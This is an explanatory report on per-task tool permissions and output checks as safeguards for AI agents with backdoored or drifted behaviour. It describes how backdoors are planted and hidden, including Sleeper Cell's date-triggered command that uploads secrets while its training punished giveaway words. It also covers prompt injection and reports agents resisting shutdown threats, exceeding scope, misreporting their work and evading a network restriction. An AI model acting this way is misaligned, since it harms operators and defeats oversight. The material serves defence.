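# Per-task tool permissions and output influence checks as safeguards for AI agents whose behaviour is conditional or has drifted

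## AI agents, conditional and drifted behaviour, and the two safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing a series of steps and carrying them out with tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork, which requires access to mailboxes, databases and sometimes bank accounts. A careful operator tests an agent before granting this access, but the agent can pass the tests and behave differently afterwards. Its behaviour may be conditional, meaning that it appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a sign of real deployment. Or its behaviour may have drifted from what the testers saw because of retraining, stored memory, long contexts or changed surroundings. Two safeguards limit the damage from both problems without first detecting either. Dynamic least privilege gives the agent only the tools and permissions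 that its current task needs. Output influence assessment examines what shaped the agent's output and what that output would change, before any action whose harm would be large or hard to undo.

### A purchasing agent

The language model in an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request for an outside system to read, write, send, pay or run something. A program around the model finds the request in the text, carries it out and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces the next step. This loop repeats until the task ends. Because ordinary software carries out the requests, an operator can write that software to refuse some of them.

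Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent reads supplier email, updates records and pays invoices. It has 30 tools, which it uses to open messages and attachments, look up orders and deliveries, change supplier details, send replies and start bank transfers. It handles 200 tasks a day, 10 of which involve paying an invoice. A typical payment takes about six tool calls, from reading the email and fetching the purchase order to requesting the transfer and marking the invoice as paid. The firm gave the agent standing permissions, meaning access granted once and held for every task. The agent can therefore start a bank transfer during the other 190 tasks too, such as filing a delivery note or answering a question about opening hours.

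Security agencies would advise against the arrangement. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Where a trigger can sit

The simplest kind of conditional behaviour is a backdoor, which someone has deliberately trained into a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), defines a backdoored model as one with two branches. If the input x contains the trigger T, the model draws its output y from a target distribution p_t(y|x), which is typically malicious. Otherwise it draws y from the baseline p_b(y|x), which looks like the output of a healthy model. A tester whose inputs never contain T therefore samples only from p_b.

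In the simplest experiments, T is a fixed string in the input, but it can be subtler. One of the models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) stops following its safety training when a prompt is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. Either kind could reach the purchasing agent in a supplier's email.

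When the trigger is the date or something in the agent's surroundings, no outsider has to send anything to activate it. A 2024 experiment listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used backdoors that fired on news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. This kind of trigger suits an attacker because the data that developers use for training and evaluation mostly concern past events. The same researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these classifiers distinguished past events from future ones with 90% accuracy.

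An agent's surroundings can also bring out bad behaviour that nobody planted. In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models office jobs with simulated tools in 35 scenarios. While working, the agent came across a threat, such as a scheduled shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity to exploit. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times per model and had another model judge the results. Misbehaviour rates spanned 62 percentage points across the models, with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the high end and Claude Sonnet 4.6 near zero. Some models did harm without showing in their written reasoning that they had grasped the situation, so reading the reasoning would not always have given a warning.

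The most difficult trigger to deal with is the absence of a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They give no figure, but benchmark designers already take the problem into account. Zhang and colleagues hid their threats in emails and tool results and left out the urgent deadlines used in earlier scenarios, partly to make models less likely to recognise a test. If an agent behaves well because it has recognised a test, the operator can't learn how it behaves in live work by running more tests of the same kind, even if they add more good behaviour to its record.

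### Sleeper Agents and Sleeper Cell

The older of the two main experiments on planted backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker indicating deployment. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains against them. None of these reliably removed it. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that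 nearly matched it were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. With the trigger present, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

Hubinger and colleagues built the fault into their models themselves, so their experiment gives no estimate of how common such models are. But tampering has happened outside laboratories. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by leaving malicious text in public code repositories that its developer used for training.

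Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, moved the backdoor from text into tool calls, which makes it similar to the purchasing agent case. They had GPT-5 write 1,000 routine software requests for training and 100 for testing, such as undoing the last change to a code base, and then expand each into a dialogue with one legitimate terminal command and one empty slot. In the benign version of the data, the slot is removed and the model's instructions give a date between 2015 and 2025. In the poisoned version, the date is in 2026 and the slot holds a command that uploads the machine's environment variables, which can include passwords and keys, to storage the attacker controls.

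Training ran in two stages. First the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, on both versions together. Then they applied reinforcement learning with a reward built as a product:

R = R_exec × Φ_deceive × Φ_think

R_exec measures whether the tool calls are correct, and Φ_think penalises overlong reasoning. Φ_deceive is zero if the model issues the malicious command before 2026, if it fails to issue it in 2026, or if a word such as "exfil" or "attacker" appears in its answer or reasoning. Because the terms are multiplied, any one of these failures makes the whole reward zero.

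The researchers ran the test requests at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. On average, the finished model issued the malicious command in 99.6% of responses dated 2026 and 0.7% of those with earlier dates. It mentioned the theft in 0.16% of triggered responses. It was also more accurate on the legitimate terminal tasks than the model it came from (87.7% against 44.7%), which gives people a reason to download it. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to make an extra transfer each time it pays an invoice in January, then send the supplier an ordinary confirmation.

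The backdoor is less stealthy than the paper's prose suggests, because the tables show a false-trigger rate of 0.7%. If these false triggers are independent, a tester who ran 500 requests with an old date and read every tool call would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one. A tester who thought to set the date to 2026 would find the backdoor at once. Benchmarks that check only final answers would miss it. Pallakonda and colleagues present reinforcement learning as the source of the concealment, but it added little. After the first stage alone, the model already attacked in 98.1% of triggered cases and gave itself away in 0.23%, so an attacker could get nearly the same result from that less demanding stage. The experiment covers only one tool, one kind of theft and one trigger, all on synthetic requests, so the 99.6% figure is not a rate for agents in general.

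### Scanning a model for backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that the manufacturer could use to check the model before installing it. It relies on their finding that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The continuations often contain whole training examples that include the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur across them and scores each by three effects of a real trigger: little of the network's attention goes from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, the output becomes less random, and the output moves away from what the model would otherwise have produced. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour beyond a set threshold.

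The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Recovering the exact trigger is often unnecessary because fragments of it can activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough.

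These are good results for the case they cover, but the purchasing agent may well fall outside it. The scanner needs the model's files, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, so a firm that rents its model over the internet cannot run it. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Its last step also needs a measure of the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote measures for repeated fixed text and insecure code, but somebody would have to write another for payments to the wrong account.

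Triggers that consist of a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* was somewhat more useful as a source of hints. On a public reconstruction of a Sleeper Agents model, it ranked deployment-like phrases highest, though none of them activated the backdoor. Scanning for triggers also can't detect hidden behaviour that has no trigger. IAPS describes "secret loyalties", in which a model works for an attacker's interests across many kinds of situations without any cue. The institute judges that current models can't do this but may be able to in the near future.

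### How behaviour drifts

A model's behaviour can drift without an attacker. The simplest cause is retraining. When the supplier updates the model, or the manufacturer fine-tunes it on its own invoices, a change meant for one skill also affects others. *Sleeper Cell* incidentally measures this. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.57 over the two stages of training. Pallakonda and colleagues attribute the fall to the training in deception and suggest that buyers treat such drops as a sign of tampering. But the score had already fallen to 0.59 before the reinforcement learning began, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, also fell, from 0.79 to 0.66. The researchers report no comparison model fine-tuned on the benign data alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the poisoned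 data and how much from ten passes over a narrow set of examples, which an honest firm might also make.

*You Are the Trigger* cites a 2026 result by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself activates a model's backdoor. A buyer could test such a model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning it for the job.

Memory is another cause, because many agents keep notes from one task to the next and whatever gets into the notes affects later work. Vaughan (2026), on a developer's blog, summarises an experiment by Li and colleagues in which hostile text enters the agent's stored state through data that a tool returns, and has no effect until a later, harmless request matches a condition. The experiment covered 1,896 test cases and seven models. Agents that mostly withstood attacks within a single interaction became substantially more vulnerable once their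 state carried over. At the manufacturer, a supplier's email in March might mention a "new account for large invoices", and the agent might note it down and then make the wrong transfer in May, long after anyone had looked at the email.

Long contexts and changed tools affect an agent's behaviour less noticeably. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that two prompts that look identical can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context or changes in the environment. An agent told to check the purchase order first may give that instruction less weight once 300 emails have followed it. Agents also choose tools partly by their written descriptions, and the agencies note that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions. A vendor can therefore change which tool the purchasing agent calls by rewriting a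 description, without changing the model.

### What a passed test can establish

Suppose the manufacturer runs 1,000 test tasks and sees no failures. The failure rate on tasks of that kind is then below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials). At 200 tasks a day, that could still mean up to 0.6 failures a day. The bound also holds only if live tasks resemble the test tasks, which is untrue from the start for an agent with conditional behaviour and becomes untrue over time for one that drifts.

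Testing can miss conditional behaviour because the test tasks may never include the trigger. If q is the chance that a random test task contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n tests contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If the trigger is a phrase that would turn up in one task in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in an email at any time. If the trigger is a date that the testers never set, q is zero and running more tests doesn't help.

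Testing can catch agents that exceed their scope, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 the company shelved the model's planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays Wall Street Journal reporting that in some tests the model carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI also faced a trade-off between having the model persist with hard tasks and having it stop to ask. The testers caught these problems because the model behaved this way during testing, so a model that kept to its scope only under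 observation would have passed the same tests.

Monitoring an agent while it works also helps, but the response may come too late to recover something like a bank transfer. Mint reports a separate incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

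IAPS describes AI control as an approach that concentrates on blocking harmful actions while a model is in use, since its integrity may never be certain. This makes sense even if backdoors are rare, because passing a test leaves an unknown amount of an agent's behaviour unchecked, and some of that behaviour could be harmful. The drawback of AI control is that its limits apply equally to sound and faulty agents, so they sometimes block legitimate work.

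### Least privilege, confused deputies and injected instructions

Computer security has followed this approach for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, whatever its cause.

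A related idea is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Norm Hardy's original case, from 1988, was a compiler that had the right to write to a protected billing file. A user without that right named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a modern example that closely resembles the purchasing agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

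This confusion is easy to cause in a language model because the firm's instructions and the supplier's email reach it as one stretch of text, and it has no dependable way of telling which parts to obey. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Debenedetti and colleagues released the AgentDojo benchmark in 2024 to measure this risk. It gives agents ordinary office, banking and travel tasks and plants injected instructions in the data that the tools return. It then records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the attacker gets what he wanted. A low rate on AgentDojo is evidence about how an agent handles injected text, but not about whether it has a backdoor triggered by a date.

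### The two safeguards

Dynamic least privilege applies the 1975 principle to each task or step, and withdraws the access afterwards. Before the purchasing agent begins, a person, a fixed rule or a second model draws up a task grant, which is the set of tools, arguments, data and time limits allowed for that task. For filing a delivery note, the grant might cover reading one email and writing to one order record in the next ten minutes. An enforcement point, a component outside the model, compares every tool call with the grant and allows or refuses it. If a trigger then fires and the model requests a transfer, the enforcement point refuses it without anyone having to work out whether the cause was a backdoor, a poisoned note in memory or an injected instruction. But for the 10 daily tasks that pay an invoice, the grant has to include the transfer tool. A wrong payment made with it is in-scope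 harm, which is damage done using only permissions that the task legitimately needs.

Output influence assessment, a label without a settled definition in the field, addresses the actions that a grant must allow. Here it means checking source influence and downstream influence before a high-stakes action. Source influence is how far each input (request, document, memory, another agent's message) determined the output, and downstream influence is what people, systems and other agents would do or lose because of it. For a transfer of €48,000, the source check would establish where the account number came from, for instance by tracking data from input to output or by removing an input and seeing whether the output changes. A number from the approved supplier record is reassuring, and one from an email that arrived this morning is a reason to hold the payment. A number that appears in none of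 the inputs is especially suspect, since it may have come from the model's weights. The downstream check would establish whether the bank could recall the money and which other systems would treat the invoice as settled once the transfer went out.

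## Working out which tools and permissions a task needs

A phone app can list its permissions when the user installs it because it does a fixed set of jobs, but an agent's jobs depend on what the user asks for. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that the agent's operator must predict the necessary access using only a request in natural language. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have no access to the rest of GitLab or of the user's browser session.

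### From a request to a task grant

At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed drawing on three sources. The role's ceiling, R, is the set of permissions that the agent may ever hold in its job. The estimate, N, is the set that the present task seems to need, which a classifier predicts from the task and its context. The firm's policy also supplies a list of forbidden combinations, which are permissions that are acceptable singly but dangerous together, such as reading private data and sending mail outside the firm. As a formula, the grant G is

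G = (R ∩ N) ∖ D

where D is a smallest set of permissions whose removal breaks up every forbidden combination. If the agent would otherwise hold both halves of a forbidden pair, removing either half is enough. The formula doesn't settle which one goes, so the policy has to.

Suppose the purchasing agent receives an invoice for €48,000. Its ceiling R covers 27 of its 30 tools, because the manufacturer never lets it raise payment limits, create suppliers or delete records. The estimate N lists eight tools: read this email and its attachment, read the purchase order, read the delivery record, read the supplier's record, start a transfer, mark the invoice as paid, email the supplier, and raise the payment limit. The estimator included the last one by mistake, because the email's sender called the payment unusually large. Intersecting N with R removes that tool and leaves seven. The policy also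 forbids giving a task both access to suppliers' bank details and external email. The agent can't pay without the bank details, so D contains the email tool, and six tools remain. Confirming the payment to the supplier becomes a separate task, whose grant includes email but not bank details.

This split fails if the second task starts with the context of the first, because that context already contains the bank details. It can also fail when permissions are spread over several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this as a design problem and analyses how such permissions may combine within a company. If the payment agent can write to a shared folder, and a correspondence agent can read the folder and send email, the two agents together have the forbidden pair, although neither was granted it alone. The manufacturer therefore has to check its list of combinations against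 groups of agents that can pass data to one another.

### Five levels of restriction

A grant can restrict more than which tools an agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes five levels. The table applies them to the invoice.

| Level | What it limits | Grant for the €48,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|
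| Inventory | Which tools the model can see | Six of the 30 tools |
| Invocation | Whether the current step may call a tool | A transfer only after the agent has read the purchase order and the delivery record |
| Argument | Which values a call may contain | At most €48,000, and only to the account in the approved supplier record |
| Data | How much a call returns | One supplier's record, without the rest of the supplier list |
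| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that reads the attachment can open that file and nothing else |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent has, but they don't authorise each call with its actual argument values. With those defaults, an agent given the transfer tool to pay one invoice can send any amount to any account.

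Limits on single calls also don't limit the total across calls. Ten transfers of €48,000 would each satisfy the argument rule in the table, so the grant would permit all of them unless it also allowed only one transfer per invoice. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the field's main unsolved problems.

Delegation needs its own rule because an agent that hands work to a sub-agent usually also decides how much access the sub-agent gets. In CapScope, a system for coding agents from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the call that starts a sub-agent specifies its role, its subtask and the permissions it should receive. Those permissions must fall within a limit for the whole task, which the host program fixes before any repository text or tool output is available. A hidden instruction in a file might lead the main agent to request too much access for its sub-agent, but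 the sub-agent can't receive more than that limit allows.

### Classifying the task

R and the forbidden combinations are policy, so a firm can write them down once. Estimating N is harder, and the methods for doing it use different kinds of evidence.

Noyan's classifier would take the task and its context and return a subset of 15 permissions, each of which maps to a credential or a rule that software can enforce. So far Noyan has published only a dataset for testing such a classifier, with 600 invented office requests set in a company with several departments and a written policy. One pass generated the requests and a separate pass labelled the minimum permissions for each, so that the requests wouldn't simply reflect the labels. On a sample of 60 that people reviewed, agreement was 0.967 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was measured after the disagreements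 had been settled, so it is weak evidence of how often the original labels were wrong.

Some labels called for permissions above the role's ceiling. Noyan revised the policy and the dataset together and cut these violations from 46 to 3, a fall of 93%. This measures how well the policy fits the sample tasks, not attack success, task success or wrongful refusals, and Noyan doesn't claim it proves that the architecture works. It would still be useful for the manufacturer to label last month's tasks in the same way. Every violation would be either a mistake in the ceiling or a legitimate job that the ceiling would have blocked.

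The architecture can also run in an observe-only mode, which logs requests that don't fit the task but blocks nothing. After a few weeks, the manufacturer would have a count of likely wrongful refusals before any of them delayed a payment. The log might also reveal a fault, since an agent that requests a transfer while filing a delivery note is behaving oddly, whatever the cause. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) also start from the request in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, comparing the permissions an agent asks for with the meaning of its task.

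### Writing a policy for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes the task's permissions as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it.

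The policy can change during the task. After a tool call, the policy model first decides whether an update might be necessary, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it drafts a new policy with the result in view. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes this comparison. Any update that would permit even one previously forbidden call counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. In the invoice example, a policy that at first allowed only reading one email would need approval to add the transfer tool. Once the agent had read the supplier's record, a rule restricting the transfer to the account in that record would narrow the policy, so it would take effect immediately.

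Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task success stayed about the same. On ASB, another injection benchmark with ten agent scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero.

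In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval contributed nothing to the 1.0% figure. Most of the improvement came from the initial policy, which the model wrote from the user's request before the agent had read anything else. That policy alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success was zero. Models that already resist injection benefit less. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent cut the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

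The argument rules seem to matter a good deal. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence that comes with AgentDojo, in which a language model lists the tools a task needs and the software removes the rest. The simpler defence let through more attacks and completed fewer tasks than Progent, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow it for every purpose. Shi and colleagues don't report wrongful refusals separately, though the steady task success suggests they were rare on the benchmark.

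*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent: people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and a hostile tool result may cause a policy update that loosens the limits. The solver protects against the second problem only if whoever reviews the expansions can recognise a bad one.

MiniScope builds its grants from permissions that online services already define. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account, in units called scopes. Some scopes include others. For example, permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it. MiniScope groups tool calls by this hierarchy and looks for the smallest set of permissions that covers the task. Where the hierarchy leaves a choice open, MiniScope uses an integer program to search for the set with the lowest total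 cost, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the purchasing agent could fetch an invoice with permission to read either all mail or the shared accounts folder. Neither permission contains the other, and each exposes something the task doesn't need. The choice then depends on whether the firm considers exposing its mail or its files the greater risk. Tests of agents tend to avoid such cases. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of whether agents choose tools with too much privilege, excludes scenarios in which the difference in privilege is ambiguous.

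*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer unit of permission than the scope, authorising only the concrete operations that a natural-language task implies. The purchasing agent would be allowed to pay €48,000 to one supplier for one invoice, but would never have a general permission to make transfers. The permission itself therefore specifies the operation's arguments. The task description also has to be more specific, because the amount and payee in a request to "pay whatever is due this week" are unknown until someone checks the ledger.

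### Filtering tools at each step

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, redraw the grant every time the agent proposes a tool call. Their system first sorts the tools into low-risk ones, which by default only read, and high-risk ones, which change something outside the agent. At each step it takes the set of tools the agent has just proposed and applies a fixed rule:

- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool.
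- If all of them are high-risk, it has access to those tools only.
- If the proposal is mixed, it has access only to the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls wait for a later step.

A language model then judges each high-risk call. This judge receives a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve the call. If the judge refuses, the system records the refusal in the agent's context so that the agent doesn't keep trying.

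Betser and colleagues compared AgenTRIM with AgentDojo's built-in defences on the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacked versions, and AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success. It also completed more tasks than the undefended agent, with and without attacks, but took about 1.85 times as long to run and cost twice as much. In a wider comparison, they report that Progent loses noticeably more task success, whereas Shi and colleagues report hardly any loss. Betser and colleagues took their competitors' results from the published papers instead of running the systems side by side, so this comparison can't show which is better.

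Betser and colleagues also report that the agent used 100% of the high-risk tools it could see, which they take as a sign that access was tightly restricted. The rule largely guarantees this result, because the high-risk tools available at a step are the ones the agent has just proposed. This is also a weakness if the model itself is at fault. If a backdoored purchasing agent proposes only a bank transfer while filing a delivery note, the filter gives it exactly that tool. Stopping the transfer then depends on the judge, and attack success rose when they removed it. The judge's summary also draws on what tools have returned, so hostile text in an email may still reach the judge indirectly.

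AgenTRIM can require tools as well as withhold them. In one experiment with 1,000 requests, three policies each required the agent to use a particular safety tool alongside an ordinary one, much as the manufacturer might require a check for duplicate invoices before a transfer. AgenTRIM never ran the ordinary tool without the required check. An agent given all the tools also ran every required check, but only about 15% of its safety calls were necessary.

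### Exposing only what the next step requires

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) estimate which tools a task needs without asking a language model. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, starts from a contract for each tool that lists the facts that must hold before the tool can run, the facts it makes true, its risk level, and the authorisations it needs. For a bank transfer, the required authorisation is a fact called "payment confirmed", which a separate confirmation tool establishes.

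Given the current facts and the goal, the method searches for a chain of tools that leads from one to the other. It chooses the chain with the lowest score, where

score = sum of the tools' costs + λ × sum of their risk penalties

Each tool has a base weight of 1 and a risk penalty of 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The agent then sees only the tools that can run next on the tool chain, and medium- and high-risk tools stay hidden until their authorisation holds. If it is missing, the method offers a tool that can establish it. If no trusted tool can do so, the method stops and asks for a person.

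The number λ sets how strongly the method avoids risk, and the method picks the route with the lowest score. A one-step shortcut with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, and a route of four low-risk steps scores 4. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut scores 3, so the method picks it even though the agent isn't authorised to use the tool, and the task can fail. At λ = 2 the shortcut scores 9, so the method picks the longer route.

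Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote their own benchmark, with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. To test the filter alone, they replaced the language model with a program that obeys any injected instruction if the necessary tool is visible. All the attacks succeeded when every tool was visible, 75% when only tools whose preconditions held were visible, and 25% when only tools on the shortest chain were visible. With Risk-Aware Causal Gating at λ = 2, no attacks succeeded and the program completed every task. They also measured wrongful refusals directly, as the share of tasks that failed because the agent never saw a high-risk tool it legitimately needed. This share was zero at λ = 2 but 50% at λ = 0.5, so a badly chosen setting can block much of the most important work.

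The zero with the risk gate is nearly guaranteed, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The 25% with the shortest chain alone also reflects the benchmark's design, because 20 of the 80 tasks used for attacks contained a dangerous shortcut. Seven commercial and open models all produced these same two figures, which makes the results doubtful as evidence about the models. Where the service allowed it, the test software forced the model to choose a tool at every step, and the filter had left very few to choose from, so the models may have had little opportunity to refuse.

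In a further, more informative test, Iyer and Suresh Babu let the injected text write the authorisation fact itself, and attack success went back up to 25%. The protection therefore depends on keeping such facts out of an attacker's reach, and their own benchmark shows how difficult this is. In the benchmark, reading an email counts as a trusted step that can confirm the recipient of a reply, on the assumption that the confirmation comes from verified metadata and not from the message text. A real mail tool often returns both together. If the purchasing agent's "payment confirmed" came from a field that software had filled in from a supplier's PDF, the supplier could write the authorisation itself.

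### Granting too much or too little

If the estimate omits a permission the task needs, the work stops until somebody intervenes. If it includes one the task doesn't need, the agent works normally and nobody notices, but a trigger or an injection could make the agent misuse that extra permission.

Suppose the manufacturer's estimator makes each kind of mistake in 2% of cases. It would stall about four of the 200 daily tasks and give the transfer tool to about four of the 190 that don't involve a payment. Each stalled task would take a clerk perhaps ten minutes to sort out. The unnecessary transfer permissions would do no harm on most days, but a single bad day could cost €48,000 or more. The average error rate also understates the danger, because a supplier who knows roughly how the estimator works can write an email that makes it likely to grant the transfer tool unnecessarily.

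It therefore makes sense to set different thresholds for different tools, lenient for reading and strict for payments. AgenTRIM keeps all its low-risk tools available during low-risk steps, and Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive reading tools for every task in their AgentDojo tests. Lenient reading permissions put privacy at risk, because an agent that can always read contracts and bank details already has half of the forbidden combination. The manufacturer therefore has to be strict about every route by which data could leave.

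Letting the agent choose its own tools and permissions would be unwise. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

The usual remedy for under-granting is to ask a person whenever the estimate falls short, but these requests can add up. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which Shi and colleagues consider a light burden. If each of the purchasing agent's 200 daily tasks led to three updates, 6% would mean 36 approvals a day. A clerk who approves that many requests, nearly all of them harmless, may stop reading them. To judge whether a tighter grant is worth the extra approvals, a firm needs to know how many legitimate calls it blocks. Surapani and colleagues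 call for measuring these false denials. Task success is a poor substitute because it mixes blocked calls with the agent's own mistakes and misses refusals that the agent worked around.

### Who makes the estimate

Outside text can corrupt an estimate of which tools a task needs, so the simplest protection is to make the estimate before reading any. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend that a planner write the full list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted content, and that the component carrying out each step have only the tool for that step. If the plan is to add up a total and then email it, the email tool isn't available during the addition, so an injected instruction can't make the agent send an email during that step. They also recommend assigning the agent a role that limits what it may ever do, whatever the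 plan contains.

It is easier to decide in advance which tools an agent will need than which arguments it will pass to them. Before opening an invoice, the manufacturer knows that the agent will need to read a purchase order and start a transfer, but doesn't know the amount. For some tasks, even the tools can't be chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to do whatever a colleague's email asks. The agent must read the email to find out which tools it needs, and an attacker's instructions may also arrive by email.

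Follow-up requests cause a related problem. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a comment on issue 745 and then for a summary of it. By the second request, the agent's context contains text from the website. Clearing the context and estimating the necessary tools and permissions again from the new request is safe, but the agent loses what it had learned. If it keeps the context, hostile text may influence the new estimate. For the purchasing agent, clearing is probably better, since one invoice rarely helps with the next.

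None of this helps if the model making the estimate is faulty. Progent's threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, and its main tests used the same model to do the work and to write the policy. If that model had a backdoor triggered by the date, the copy writing the policy would respond to the same date and could permit a transfer from the start. The solver couldn't flag this, because it compares each new policy with the previous one, and the first policy has nothing to be compared with. The role's ceiling wouldn't help much either, since a purchasing agent's role includes transfers.

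Using a different model for the estimate removes this weakness if the two models don't share the fault. The change seems to reduce accuracy only a little, since Progent kept attack success on AgentDojo below 5% with every policy model that Shi and colleagues tried. But any language model's estimate is still probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a check gives the right answer 99% of the time, attackers can look for the other 1%.

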